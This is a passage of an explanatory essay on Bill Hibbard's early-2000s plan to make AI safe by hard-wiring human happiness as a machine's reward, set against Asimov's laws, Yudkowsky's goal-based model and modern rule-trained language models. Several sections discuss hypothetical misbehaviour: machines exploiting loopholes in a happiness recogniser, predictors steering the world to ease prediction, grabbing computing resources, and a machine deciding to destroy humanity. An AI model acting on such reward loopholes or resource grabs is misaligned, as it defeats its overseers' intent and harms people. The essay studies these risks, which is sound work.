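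In 1988 Federico Bermúdez-Rattoni, John Garcia and colleagues reported that rats learned to avoid a taste even when the illness came while they were under anaesthetic. This counts against any claim that learning across long delays always requires consciousness. Hibbard could reply that this is a special case, unlike learning to sow tomatoes, because rats are predisposed to associate new flavours with nausea and meet few new flavours in a day, which leaves few possible causes to choose between.

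### Chess, reasoning and language

Hibbard used chess to explain to Yudkowsky how planning fits into learning. In a new situation, people plan consciously by simulating what might happen. With repetition, the planned behaviour becomes unconscious, and later plans can use it as a single step. A beginner has to work out that a knight can attack the king and queen at once, while a master sees this fork immediately and thinks about how to reach it. Hibbard wrote that the beginner may consider just as many alternatives, but the master's consist of larger units learned through many earlier plans.

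Psychologists had good evidence for the larger units. In the 1940s Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters did not search many more moves than weaker experts. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. When the position came from a real game, a master placed about four times as many pieces correctly as a beginner, but the master had almost no advantage when the pieces were placed randomly. Later studies found that stronger players also look further ahead, so learned patterns are only part of their skill.

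In *Basal ganglia role in learning rewarded actions and executing previously learned choices*, Mulcahy, Atwood and Kuznetsov (2020) suggest how a brain might turn a deliberate choice into a habit. In their computer model, the basal ganglia first learn which of two options brings a reward. With repetition, direct connections between two areas of the frontal cortex strengthen until they can produce the choice without the basal ganglia's learned connections. When the researchers moved the reward to the other option, the model needed the basal ganglia again to switch.

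A plan also helps a player learn from the result. Suppose a player gives up a bishop to expose the enemy king and then wins by attacking that king. The player knows from the plan why the sacrifice mattered, and so can credit it and ignore the forty other moves. In the 2005 essay, Hibbard said that people were better than any computer program at learning from their plans in this way. Most chess programs of the time searched through possible futures but learned little from the search.

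AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, closed that gap. Its neural network suggests promising moves without looking ahead, and its search procedure uses those suggestions to look ahead. The program then trains the network to suggest the moves that the search chose, so the next search starts from better suggestions and finds still better moves to train on. AlphaZero began with random play and surpassed the best conventional chess program within hours. Hibbard had described much the same cycle fifteen years earlier, although he gave no algorithm for it.

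Hibbard saw planning as one of several abilities that depend on the simulation model. He told Yudkowsky on 12 December 2002 that the model is the basis of reasoning from goals, and that such reasoning emerges from any robust implementation of reinforcement learning. In 2004 he added language, which he described as a representation of the model that brains can exchange. A gardener can learn from a neighbour in a minute what might otherwise take a summer of growing tomatoes, and need not discover every cause from reward. Language thus lets one person's experience train another person's simulator, although Hibbard noted a common prejudice that people learn less well from books than by trial and error.

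Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, had identified a difficulty for theories of this kind in the *Learning and Memory* section of *The Society of Mind* (1986). Reward can strengthen a solution to a hard problem only after someone has found it, so reward alone does not explain how people find solutions. Simulation is part of an answer, because a person can try out ideas in imagination and reject most of them, but it does not explain where the ideas come from. Yudkowsky made a related point when he wrote that a programmer reasons from abstract goals to code that nobody has rewarded before. He accepted that such a mind needs a simulation model, but he disagreed with Hibbard about whether goals or reinforcement came first.

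### Separate processes for knowledge and motive

The 2004 paper used these ideas to outline an artificial brain with many interacting learning processes. Some of them are rewarded for accurate prediction. One, for example, might take in raw images and the commands that move the body, and build a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings that does not depend on the viewer's position. It is rewarded for correctly predicting how the image will change as the body moves. Other processes use this picture to predict how objects will behave over longer periods. Together, these processes learn the simulation model.

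Separate processes choose the machine's actions in the world. Their only reward is human happiness, and they use the model to work out which actions would produce it. Hibbard expected research on vision and language to supply each process with useful assumptions, much as evolution had done for the human brain. He also wanted the machine to keep learning to recognise people and their expressions, so what one process learned would help define another's reward.

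The division matters to the safety proposal because it would separate a machine's knowledge from its motives. A predictor is rewarded for correct predictions about the weather or a human face, however the machine uses the information. In principle, engineers could then change what the machine valued and keep everything it knew. A regulator could likewise inspect the values without understanding the whole model. If a machine instead gained its knowledge by pursuing one goal, changing that goal might leave it ignorant of things that had become important.

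Hibbard changed his mind about how to motivate accuracy. In the 2002 paper he treated it as a derived value, which the machine would learn because better simulations helped it make people happy, and he considered it safe for that reason. In 2004 he made accuracy a reward in its own right, but only for internal behaviour. By 2005 he had noticed that a machine might take resources from people to improve its predictions, so he added a rule that it should expand its computing power only when its model predicted a net gain in human happiness.

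The line between internal and external behaviour is also hard to draw. A predictor learns faster if it can control where its camera points, and turning a camera is an action in the world. More seriously, it could become more accurate by making the world easier to predict. Hibbard would answer that only the happiness-driven processes control the body. But their decisions depend on the predictors' output, so the predictors still influence what happens.

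Experiments on rats give the separation partial support. In the early 1980s Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made them ill after they had eaten the pellets away from the lever. When these rats could press the lever again, now without getting pellets, they pressed it less than other rats did. They had combined what they knew about the lever with the pellets' new, lower value. But Adams found that rats trained for much longer kept pressing, out of a habit that still reflected the pellets' old value.

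This is also a problem for the chess example. If plans turn into habits, the habits reflect the values that guided the plans. If engineers corrected a machine's innate values, its deliberate choices might change at once while its habits stayed the same until it relearned them.

### Learning from simulated experience

Richard Sutton, who co-invented temporal-difference learning, had combined learning and simulation in a working program, Dyna, in 1990. Researchers call this approach model-based reinforcement learning. The learner learns how the world responds to its actions and can use that knowledge to look ahead, whereas a model-free learner improves only from what actually happens to it. After each real step, Dyna updates its values and records what the action led to. It then picks earlier situations and actions at random, looks up their results in its model, and learns from them as if they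 had just happened.

In the earlier example of the light, tone and juice, the tone has a value of 0.5 after one real trial, and the light still has a value of 0. If the learner then replays the trial three times from memory, using the same formula, the light's value rises to 0.6875 and the tone's to 0.9375. Without the replays, the learner would need four real trials to reach these values.

The order of the simulated events also matters. A single run from light to juice would raise the light's value from 0 to 0.25. Working backwards would raise it to 0.375, because the learner would first have raised the tone's value to 0.75.

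Sutton and Barto tested Dyna in a small simulated maze for their 1998 textbook, which Hibbard later cited. The program needed about 25 runs to find a near-optimal route without simulated steps, about five runs with five simulated steps after each real one, and three runs with fifty. In another maze, they opened a shortcut after the program had settled on a longer route. Basic Dyna never found the shortcut, because its model didn't include it and further simulation only reinforced the longer route.

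Hibbard was right that simulation helps with credit assignment, but the idea was already in the textbooks. He went too far when he wrote on SL4 that "any known effective solution" requires a simulation model. Sutton and Barto also describe methods that keep a fading record of recent actions and need no model. In 2019 a program called OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which a match lasts about 45 minutes, without simulating the future, though it had played the equivalent of some 45,000 years of the game. Hibbard made a more defensible claim on a slide from his 2004 talk, that a brain must simulate the world to solve the problem "efficiently".

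There is also good evidence that animals' brains replay events at high speed. The hippocampus, a structure important for memory, contains "place cells", each of which fires when a rat is in a particular spot. In 2006 David Foster and Matthew Wilson recorded these cells as rats paused after running along a track. The cells fired again in reverse order, replaying in a fraction of a second a route that had taken the rat several seconds. Hibbard's theory requires this compression, and reverse order is the efficient order in the example above.

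Replay can also represent future paths. Brad Pfeiffer and Foster reported in 2013 that, before rats set off for a remembered goal in an open arena, their place cells often traced the path they were about to take. Some of these paths were new combinations of start and goal. In 2012 Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues interrupted the brain activity that accompanies replay in awake rats, and the rats became worse at learning a task that required remembering where they had just been. Stephen Gomperts and colleagues found in 2015 that reward-responsive cells in the midbrain's dopamine area fired in coordination with replay when rats were resting but awake. This is close to Hibbard's prediction that the ordinary reward mechanism would work on simulated events.

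It is less certain that replay guides the next decision. Anna Gillespie and colleagues reported in 2021 that it did not predict where rats would go next, and often represented places that had brought rewards in the past. Replay may serve mainly to preserve memories. Either way, the replayed routes take seconds or minutes to travel, and nobody has shown that replay connects actions with rewards months later.

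Recent AI agents are a fuller test of the engineering. In 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues described DreamerV3 in *Nature*. It learns a world model from its own experience, then improves its behaviour by practising in imagined sequences of about fifteen steps. It uses a learned estimate of the value of everything beyond the last step instead of imagining the whole delay. In the video game Minecraft, it became the first program to find diamonds without learning from human players. Finding diamonds requires gathering wood, making tools and mining iron, and the program received small rewards along the way.

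Hafner's next agent, Dreamer 4, also from 2025, comes closer to Hibbard's division between knowledge and motive. It learned its world model mainly from recordings of people playing Minecraft, then learned to pursue rewards inside that model without playing the real game during training. When it did play the real game, it was able to reach a diamond, but in fewer than one game in a hundred. MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019, works without this division. Its model predicts only what matters for choosing moves, such as rewards and likely winners, so the model may lack information that a different goal would require.

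These programs also show why Hibbard's argument about compressed time applies mainly to brains. A computer can store an action and its result for four months and learn from the pair as easily as if they were a second apart. Credit assignment gets harder for it as the number of steps and possible causes in between grows. Simulation helps because it provides more practice, and a program that can skip from sowing to harvest has fewer steps to consider.

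### Is the simulator conscious?

James Rogers, who had challenged Hibbard on SL4 over his claim about learning, also objected to his account of consciousness. He complained of "suitcase terms", words with so many meanings that they made rigorous discussion almost impossible. Hibbard replied that his claim was "pretty rigorous". He wrote that the simplest brains can process events only as they happen, but that at some level of evolution "brains break free of 'now'". He added that temporal credit assignment was a well-known and rigorous problem.

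Hibbard was right about credit assignment, and it is fairly clear what it means for a brain to process an event that is not happening. But Rogers's complaint still applies to the word "consciousness". Evidence from Dyna, replay and Dreamer supports the claim that simulation helps a learner. To support Hibbard's account of consciousness, experiments would have to show that simulation and experience are always present or absent together, and that a process of the same kind without simulation is unconscious.

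In a 1998 experiment that comes close to such a test, Robert Clark and Larry Squire played people a tone and then blew a puff of air at their eye. When the tone lasted until the puff, people learned to blink in time whether or not they had noticed that the tone predicted the puff. When a silent gap of half a second or a second separated the two, only people who had noticed the pattern learned to blink in time. This suggests that awareness helps the brain connect events across a gap. But the gap was short and predictable, so by Hibbard's account the ordinary mechanism should have been enough. Later researchers have also disputed how much awareness matters in this kind of learning.

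Other evidence separates imagination from consciousness. In 2007 Demis Hassabis and colleagues asked patients with damage to the hippocampus to imagine scenes such as a sandy beach. Most could produce only fragments, yet all were plainly conscious. Rats' place cells also replay routes during deep sleep, and people woken from deep sleep often report no experience. Hibbard could defend the theory by saying that the patients' simulators still worked when they had input from the senses. But this would make the theory harder to test, because almost any conscious perception would then count as simulation.

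Hibbard weakened the link in 2004. He accepted the linguist Ray Jackendoff's observation that people are conscious of sights and sounds, including words in their heads, but not of the thinking that produces them. For example, a sentence usually comes to mind fully formed. Hibbard concluded that consciousness "does not make decisions or solve puzzles, but merely observes". He argued that the brain's main simulator should work with raw sensory material because this gives it the most flexibility. But if unconscious processes do the thinking and consciousness only observes, it is hard to see how consciousness provides the evolutionary advantage he had claimed for it in 2002.

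In rival theories, the essential feature of consciousness is different. In global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars developed and Hibbard cited in his poster, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. In *The Role of Consciousness in Memory*, Franklin used a computer model based on this theory to explain how conscious events help people learn and remember. He agreed with Hibbard that consciousness helps learning, but in his account it helps by sharing information, which may concern the present or an imagined future. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in that state.

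*Neurotypical subjective experience is caused by a hippocampal simulation* probably gives the account closest to Hibbard's. It attributes the sense of being a mind and body in the world to the network that builds memories of events. The patients Hassabis studied are a problem for this account too, because damage to the hippocampus did not appear to remove that sense.

The theories disagree about an agent like Dreamer 4. It processes experiences that are not occurring and learns from them, so it meets the definition that Hibbard defended against Rogers. Hibbard said that consciousness was no "simple linear simulator like a weather model" and had many interacting threads, but he never specified how many were enough. A global workspace theorist would ask whether the agent shares information widely among its parts, and a higher-order theorist would ask whether it represents its own states. The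 neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Ned Block emphasise biology and regard conscious machines as a distant prospect at best (Schwitzgebel, 2026). In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel reviews these positions and finds that none settles the question.

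## Why controlling the values seemed enough to control the machine

Hibbard's plan for safe machines depends on the claim that engineers who set a machine's innate values do not also have to control its thoughts or later goals. He first argued for this claim in the 2001 column, after rejecting the best-known alternative, giving the machine laws. The plan does not require his account of consciousness to be right.

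### The case against laws

Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics first appeared in his 1942 story "Runaround". A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders, except those that would break the first law. It must protect itself, as long as this doesn't conflict with the other two laws. In the stories, engineers build the laws into the robots' brains, so a robot is physically unable to break them.

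The robots still go wrong, because they have to interpret the laws. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treated the stories as tests of an engineering design. In one, a robot told to pull a bar "firmly" bends it and ruins an experiment, because the robot is far stronger than a person. In another, a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as injury, so it tells people whatever they want to hear. The term "human being" is also unclear, since a designer could define it by skin colour or accent. Even with good definitions, a robot needs judgement. In Asimov's first robot story, for example, Robbie knocks the breath out of a girl while snatching her from the path of a tractor.

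Asimov welcomed the ambiguity because it gave him plots, so his stories can't show how often a real machine would fail, but Hibbard's argument didn't depend on them. Hibbard wrote in the column that laws are "inevitably ambiguous", and someone has to apply them. In the 2002 paper, he argued that if intelligent machines judged their own laws, nothing would protect people from a bad judgement, while the complexity of the cases would overwhelm human judges. He concluded that legal judgement is an intelligent behaviour, which a mind learns by reinforcement according to its values. A machine with laws would therefore fall back on its values whenever a law was unclear.

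In the column, Hibbard also describes "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Lawyers look for loopholes when a client wants something the law seems to forbid. The machine likewise already has a goal, and its laws only block certain ways of reaching it. A more intelligent machine will find more ways that the lawmakers overlooked. Hibbard wanted to remove the motive for looking. A machine that wanted people to be happy would have no reason to seek a gap in a rule against harming them.

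This is a good argument against relying on laws alone, but "happy" is no clearer a word than "harm". Hibbard avoided defining it by having a machine learn from examples of happy and unhappy people, but this makes the choice of examples vague instead. A machine might also find loopholes in the recogniser, and his critics explored this possibility in thought experiments about drugs and smiling faces.

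### The argument in steps

Hibbard never set out the whole argument in one place. The column contains only its beginning and its conclusion. The rest came out in May 2003, after Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, attacked the design guidelines of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded. Hibbard (2003) defended the critique in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a thread of messages on SL4. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

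1. Intelligent behaviour must be learned. Hibbard cited biologists for this in the 2001 column, and in October 2002 put it more strongly, as the claim that such behaviour "cannot be programmed".
2. Learning needs innate values. This is also in the 2001 column.
3. Every later goal or moral view derives from the innate values. Hibbard wrote in 2002 that students derive new emotions from innate ones, and on 11 May 2003 that complex moral systems are elaborations of simple values.
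4. Reasoning only works out how to satisfy the values, so it need only be accurate. He wrote this on 11 May 2003.
5. Values and intelligence are independent, so a machine of any intelligence can have human happiness as its value. He wrote this on 26 May 2003.
6. Therefore, as Hibbard wrote on 16 May 2003, "The right place to control the behavior of an AI is its values."

The idea that controlling a machine's values is enough to control the machine is attractive because it makes the task manageable. Nobody could follow the thoughts of a mind far more intelligent than any human, but an inspector could examine one rule that the engineers wrote before the machine learned anything.

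### Can intelligent behaviour be programmed?

On 22 October 2002 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, posted to SL4 Hibbard's claim that intelligent behaviour "cannot be programmed". Rogers (2002) replied in *New Singularity-relevant book*, "You CAN program intelligent behavior," and called this obvious. He allowed that leaving the programming to people becomes less wise for extremely complex tasks. Hibbard (2002), in *New Singularity-relevant book*, conceded that perhaps he should not have used "the absolute word 'cannot'", but maintained that the claim was true in any practical sense. He thought a programmed mind only slightly less absurd than the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book.

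The concession reduces Hibbard's claim to a prediction that engineers won't manage to program intelligent behaviour. Doing so is logically possible, because a trained neural network is a long list of numbers, and anyone who somehow knew the numbers could type them in. The prediction is enough for Hibbard, since people only need protection from machines that someone can build, but it needs a track record to support it.

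He pointed to the record of expert systems, programs made of hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from human specialists. Some worked well. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics. In a blind test published in 1979, outside specialists found 65 per cent of its recommendations for meningitis patients acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five Stanford specialists. Another system, XCON, chose the parts for computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation. By 1987 it had more than 6,000 rules, and its programmers had to change about half of them each year. Expert systems also had no common sense outside their subject. And nobody could write rules for many abilities, such as recognising a friend's face, because people do not know how they do it.

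Programs that learn have since overtaken hand-written ones at recognising faces, understanding speech and translating, so Hibbard's prediction has held up well for broad, flexible behaviour, but it was too strong for narrow tasks. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by searching about 200 million positions a second and judging them by criteria that its engineers had mostly written by hand.

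The failures of expert systems don't show that machines must learn by reward, since most of the programs that replaced them learned from labelled examples or from text. The failures also don't show that rules are useless as limits. In the column Hibbard called constraining behaviour by laws "equivalent" to building intelligence out of rules, and a year later he called the two problems "analogous". The weaker word is right, because a device can limit a lorry's speed without being able to drive it. But a speed limiter works because speed is easy to measure, and no gauge measures harm, so his objection applies to sweeping laws such as Asimov's and much less to narrow ones.

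The premise also becomes empty if "learned" is defined too broadly. In *The Role and Nature of Learning for an Artifact*, Bryson was writing about Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. She counted as learning any process that gives an agent a new behaviour it can perform by itself, including the design of its hardware. By that definition, Deep Blue learned chess from its programmers. Hibbard needs a narrower definition, in which the machine acquires behaviour from its own experience and its values determine which behaviour it keeps.

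### Written rules as a source of reward

Hibbard presented laws and learned values as alternatives. Companies that train language models now combine them. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a list of written principles, rather like Asimov's laws. The model used the principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, then learned from the rewritten versions. Next, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices trained another model to score answers, and its score became the reward in reinforcement learning, a signal rather like the one Hibbard proposed.

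OpenAI described a related method, deliberative alignment, in 2024. Melody Guan and colleagues trained models to recall the company's written safety rules and reason about them before answering. During reinforcement learning, a second model with access to the rules scored the answers.

The documents mix the two approaches. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks instructions much as Asimov ranked his laws. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the businesses that build on its models, then those of users. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, but keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons.

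Hibbard was right that written rules need a judge. In these methods the judge is a trained model, an arrangement he thought offered no safeguard. He did not foresee that a machine could read a law and engineers could use its interpretation to shape what the machine learns to do.

### Does learning need values?

Any learner needs a standard for judging some results better than others. For a language model learning from text, the standard is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The premise is true in this weak sense, but Hibbard needs the standard to be something the machine then tries to achieve in the world. That doesn't follow, because a weather program can learn from its wrong forecasts without trying to change the weather.

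In May 2003 Hibbard defined an AI as an information process that tries to satisfy its positive values and avoid its negative ones through reinforcement learning. On 26 May he addressed the objection that some designs do not use reinforcement values. He answered that such designs only look different, and that "at base" they are all learning to satisfy some values. He cited human brains and the theory of Ray Solomonoff, who had worked out an ideal method of prediction in the 1960s. Solomonoff's method considers every program that would have produced the data so far and gives a program half as much weight for each extra bit of length. It contains no rewards. Marcus Hutter added them in 2000 to turn the predictor into an agent, so the theory Hibbard cited supports the importance of prediction more than that of reward.

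His answer also creates a problem for the regulators in his plan. Knowing that a machine must have values "at base" doesn't help an inspector if the design has no explicit reward rule. The plan only works for machines whose values someone can find and check.

### Values from other values

Durant Schoon, another member of SL4, thought that values fixed by a programmer would be fragile and would leave the machine open to what he called "value hackers". Schoon (2003) argued in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that a machine would be safer if it understood why its values were good. It could then reconstruct them from what it knew about people and the world, even if its circumstances or its own mind changed. He added that machines would eventually design better machines, and that whoever is most capable, at some point the machine itself, should choose the values of the next generation.

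Hibbard replied two days later that this "won't work because values can only be derived from other values". Suppose a machine must choose between two sets of values, one that aims for the greatest total happiness and one that puts the least happy person first. It can predict in detail what life would be like under each, but it cannot rank them from those predictions alone. To prefer one, it must already care about something, such as fairness, and justifying that would require another value. The justifications must end at values that the machine did not choose for reasons. Hibbard noted that the SIAI's guidelines relied on value words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them.

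David Hume made much the same point in 1740, when he complained that writers on morals slide from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. It is the strongest part of Hibbard's argument, and Schoon's message contains no answer to it. But it shows less than Hibbard wanted. Schoon's machine could start from the value of doing what its makers would want if they understood the situation, and learn the rest from evidence about them. It would have a base value, as Hibbard insisted, but one quite unlike a hard-wired recogniser of happy faces. If a hacker altered one of its conclusions, it could notice that the conclusion no longer fitted the evidence. A machine with a fixed reward rule would simply learn from the altered rule. Hibbard's reply did not deal with that danger. (Anthropic has since taken up something like Schoon's wish, since its constitution explains the reasons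 for most of the rules in the hope that Claude will agree with them.)

Hibbard also assumed that a value derived from another would keep serving it. In the 2002 paper he predicted that machines would develop some interests of their own, and called these harmless because they are "derived from and hence subordinate to human interests". That inference is doubtful, and the psychologist Gordon Allport gave a counterexample in 1937. A man goes to sea to earn a living and comes to love it. Later, as a rich banker, he still longs for the sea. The longing came from the need to earn a living but has outlasted it, as the habits of Adams's overtrained rats outlasted their liking for sugar pellets. Rogers had similarly suggested on SL4 that emotions exist in animals mainly to start newborns learning, and that more complex behaviour then emerges.

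In Hibbard's favour, a machine's reward rule would never stop operating. If a derived interest began to make people unhappy, the machine would receive negative reinforcement until the interest faded. He relied on this in the column when discussing people who might one day move their minds into machines. He wrote that they would bring their selfish emotions with them but unlearn these under "constant and irresistible negative reinforcement" from new, hard-wired values. This correction can fail if the machine avoids the situations in which it would occur. Someone who stays away from all dogs after one bite never finds out that most dogs are friendly. It also fails if the machine stops learning, as most language models do when their training ends.

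### From warmth and milk to love

Hibbard wanted the innate values to be simple, and expected complexity to grow out of them. On 11 May 2003 he wrote that babies love their mothers because of simple values about "touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds". As a baby improves its model of the world, it learns that one person is the source of all these things, and its simple values become connected to a rich set of values about her. In the same way, a machine that began with simple measures of human happiness would learn what makes people happy in the long run, and would come to value friendship or good health because they lead to happiness.

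Schoon asked why this elaboration would happen at all, let alone "in the right way and for the right reasons". Hibbard answered that it was the same process by which any planner forms subgoals, and that "right reasons" was another value judgement that had to come from somewhere. He addressed the reasons but not Schoon's question about the way, which was whether engineers could predict which values would grow from the simple ones.

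In 1958 Harry Harlow reported raising baby monkeys with two dolls, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. Even the monkeys that got all their milk from the wire doll spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one. This supports Hibbard's emphasis on touch and contradicts an older theory that infants love whoever feeds them. But the monkeys had become attached to a doll. Their innate liking for warmth and softness normally leads them to a mother only because nothing else in the wild is as warm and soft. The example of babies therefore shows that simple values can grow into love in a suitable environment, but not that they would do so in a machine that can change its environment.

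### Grounding and "universal altruism"

Another objection Hibbard listed on 26 May was that human happiness is too narrow a value, and that a machine should have universal altruism, which would presumably include animals and other minds. He replied with an argument about grounding, or tying a word to sensory experience so that it has a definite meaning for the learner. He wrote that nobody can reason intelligently about horses unless the word is connected to the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses. Stevan Harnad had made the problem well known in 1990 by comparing an ungrounded machine to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

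Hibbard argued that altruism could not be a machine's first value. People can define universal altruism only in words, which will mean nothing to a machine until it has grounded its language through a great deal of reinforcement learning. Because reinforcement learning needs values from the start, the machine must have other values before it can understand altruism, and if its designers do not specify them, somebody else will. Happiness shown in faces, voices and body language avoids this circularity, because engineers could train a recogniser for it with methods they already had or soon would have.

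The reasoning was sound if reward had to drive all learning. Hibbard dropped that assumption in 2004, in a sense, with his separate processes for prediction. Those processes could learn what people mean by "altruism" before the machine had any goal in the world, and engineers could then use the concept to define the goal. Language models are now routinely built in this order. They learn to use words such as "altruism" and "harm" by predicting text, and their developers then set goals in those words. Philosophers still dispute whether such models ground their words in Hibbard's sense, but many can tell a generous act from a selfish one in an unfamiliar story, which a recogniser of facial expressions cannot do.

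Hibbard had two further objections to universal altruism. He suspected that it might be impossible to realise, like "the set of all sets that do not contain themselves", because no action gives everyone what they want. The comparison is poor, because conflicts of interest force an altruist to compromise but do not make altruism self-contradictory. They are also just as much a problem for a machine that serves the happiness of all humans. His other objection is harder to dismiss. A machine that served interests wider than human welfare might decide to destroy humanity because people are violent and xenophobic. Hibbard wrote that some people thought this might be the right thing to do, but that he could not advocate any machine that might do it.

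Schoon had objected that happiness only signals that someone has reached a goal, so it is an odd thing to make into a goal. Hibbard replied that in a person's brain, happiness signals that things are going well by that person's own values, while in the machine's brain, observing that signal is itself the value. He saw this as another advantage of using happiness, because if people's values changed, what made them happy would change too, and the machine would follow without anyone rewriting a law. He also thought this would hold when machines designed their own successors, because a machine that depended on people's reactions would have no motive to build one that did not.

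### What reasoning can and cannot change

The claim that reasoning need only be accurate assumes that a mind has separable parts. *Ethics for Machines* describes the same division, in which a world model predicts the result of each possible action, a utility function scores the results, and the machine takes the action with the highest score. Suppose a machine runs a bus company and predicts that cutting the night buses will raise profits by 10 and lower passengers' happiness by 4, while a new timetable will raise profits by 6 and happiness by 3. A machine that values profit will cut the buses, while one that values happiness will change the timetable. Both make the same predictions, and making those predictions more accurate would not change what either machine values.

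Hibbard therefore objected when the SIAI asked for safeguards inside the machine's reasoning. He argued that any sufficiently intelligent mind would model how it came to exist and what its values would lead to anyway. He wrote that such requirements belonged in a theory of intelligence, and that a theory of safety should cover only the values. Once people gave an artefact an intellect, he wrote, they would "not be able to control its thoughts".

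The machine's predictions can be right on average and still not be accurate enough to choose between plans. Suppose it compares 100 plans, none of which would make anyone happier, and each prediction has a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the plan that looks best will have a predicted gain of about 2.5 points and an actual gain of zero, because the machine has picked out its own largest overestimate. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. A machine can correct for it by distrusting its highest estimates, but a more powerful machine will compare more plans, which tends to make the largest overestimate bigger.

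Hibbard argued that values and intelligence are independent, so a machine devoted to human happiness could still be more intelligent than humans. This holds only if no fixed recipe satisfies the values perfectly. In noughts and crosses, a short list of rules guarantees at least a draw, so extra intelligence is wasted. Human aspirations, he wrote, are "insatiable", so any amount of intelligence could be used to serve them.

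In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a similar idea the "orthogonality thesis". He argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Petersen (2016) challenged part of this view in *Superintelligence as superethical*. He argued that a machine that has to learn complicated final goals must in effect reason about what they should be, and that this reasoning might lead it towards ethics. Hibbard would have asked which values guided the reasoning. But Petersen's point weakens the idea that reasoning only serves a machine's values, since a machine that is still working out what its goals mean can change them by thinking.

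Independence also gave Hibbard an argument against his critics. In June 2006 he was still using it, in *Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006), to challenge those who believed that reinforcement learning could succeed at intelligence but must fail at friendliness. He argued that if the method works for any value, it should work for friendliness. The likely answer is that people can specify some values better than others. The rules of chess define a win exactly, so a program that learns to get the reward has learned to win. No rule defines happiness that well, so a program can learn to get the reward without making anyone happy.

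### Who would choose the values

Hibbard thought safety required accurate learning and good teachers as well as a correct reward rule. In 2002 he wrote that machines would learn most of what they know from people, and that their liking for human happiness would make them good students, eager to please. They would also learn from their teachers how to balance one person's interests against another's, so the teachers had to be "sane people with good will toward other humans". By May 2003 he wanted public monitoring of the teachers and the kind of screening that applies to people who control major weapons. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that innate values settle everything, because if teachers shape how a machine resolves conflicts, they decide part of what it values.

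The larger problem, in his view, was political. The April 2001 draft of the book already had a chapter called "Public Education and Control", which he kept in the published version. He argued in the May 2003 critique that breakthroughs might come from individual researchers, but that the most powerful machines would run on computers costing $5 billion, which only governments and corporations could afford. These owners would choose the machines' values. A corporation would choose profit, and a government would choose political and military power. This is so dangerous because values are independent of intelligence, so a machine can pursue profit just as intelligently as happiness.

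Hibbard saw three options: ban intelligent machines, leave them unregulated or regulate them. He put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation "close to 1.0". Samantha Atkins, another member of SL4, thought his faith in the public was misplaced, and wrote in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) that most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map. Hibbard regarded this as contempt for ordinary people and compared it to the contempt of the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. Voters who can't find Iraq may still be able to insist on safe cars, but they depend on experts to say what makes a car safe, and the experts disagreed about what would make AI safe.

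Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation. On 29 May Hibbard produced a draft, admitting that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement. It covered any learning machine that exceeded a threshold of perhaps 10¹⁵ operations per second, 25 times the speed of the Japanese supercomputer he gave as an example. Such a machine's only initial reinforcement value had to be human happiness, as measured by a recogniser of faces, voices and body language that experts in human behaviour had trained. Inspectors would review designs, and courts would settle disputes. The most powerful chips might stop working in large clusters that lacked a certificate.

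Hibbard's proposal for a law with judges was consistent with his rejection of laws for machines. He had rejected those because they need judges, but this law governed designers, whom a court could hope to understand. It still had the usual weaknesses of a law. He defined a learning system as one whose responses to inputs change over time, which would cover a spam filter on a fast enough computer, and he had to allow exemptions for harmless programs. The speed limit is also out of date, since a single Nvidia H100 chip, on sale since 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ of the low-precision operations that AI uses per second.

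Hibbard became more explicit about the limits of engineering over the next two years. In 2004 he called the details of the reward rule "really political issues". His 2005 essay gave euthanasia and the distribution of wealth as examples of issues that no recogniser of happiness could decide for everyone. He later used the term "1% machine" for a machine that serves the most powerful 1 per cent of humanity, which he and Muehlhauser discuss in *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*. Even if its designers solved every technical problem and gave it exactly the values they intended, it would be a disaster for almost everyone else.

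## Yudkowsky's rival model of mind and the 2002–2003 debate

Hibbard claimed that controlling a machine's values is enough to control the machine. This claim depends on his theory that minds work by reinforcement. Yudkowsky's rival theory was that an AI needs only a goal, some beliefs and a way of correcting those beliefs, and that these could serve most of the functions pain and pleasure serve in animals, without the AI having either.

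Hibbard and Yudkowsky developed their theories at almost the same time. Yudkowsky circulated his first version on 18 April with the message *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), eleven days after the date on Hibbard's surviving book draft. They argued about the theories by email in December 2002 and again in May 2003.

### A mind with one goal

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described a mind with a single top goal, which he called the supergoal. Everything else the mind wants is a subgoal, which it pursues only because it predicts that doing so will lead to the supergoal. Its behaviour therefore depends on its beliefs as much as on its goal. For example, a mind that wants a wet sponge but believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge alight. When it learns that water does, it will switch to water without changing its goal.

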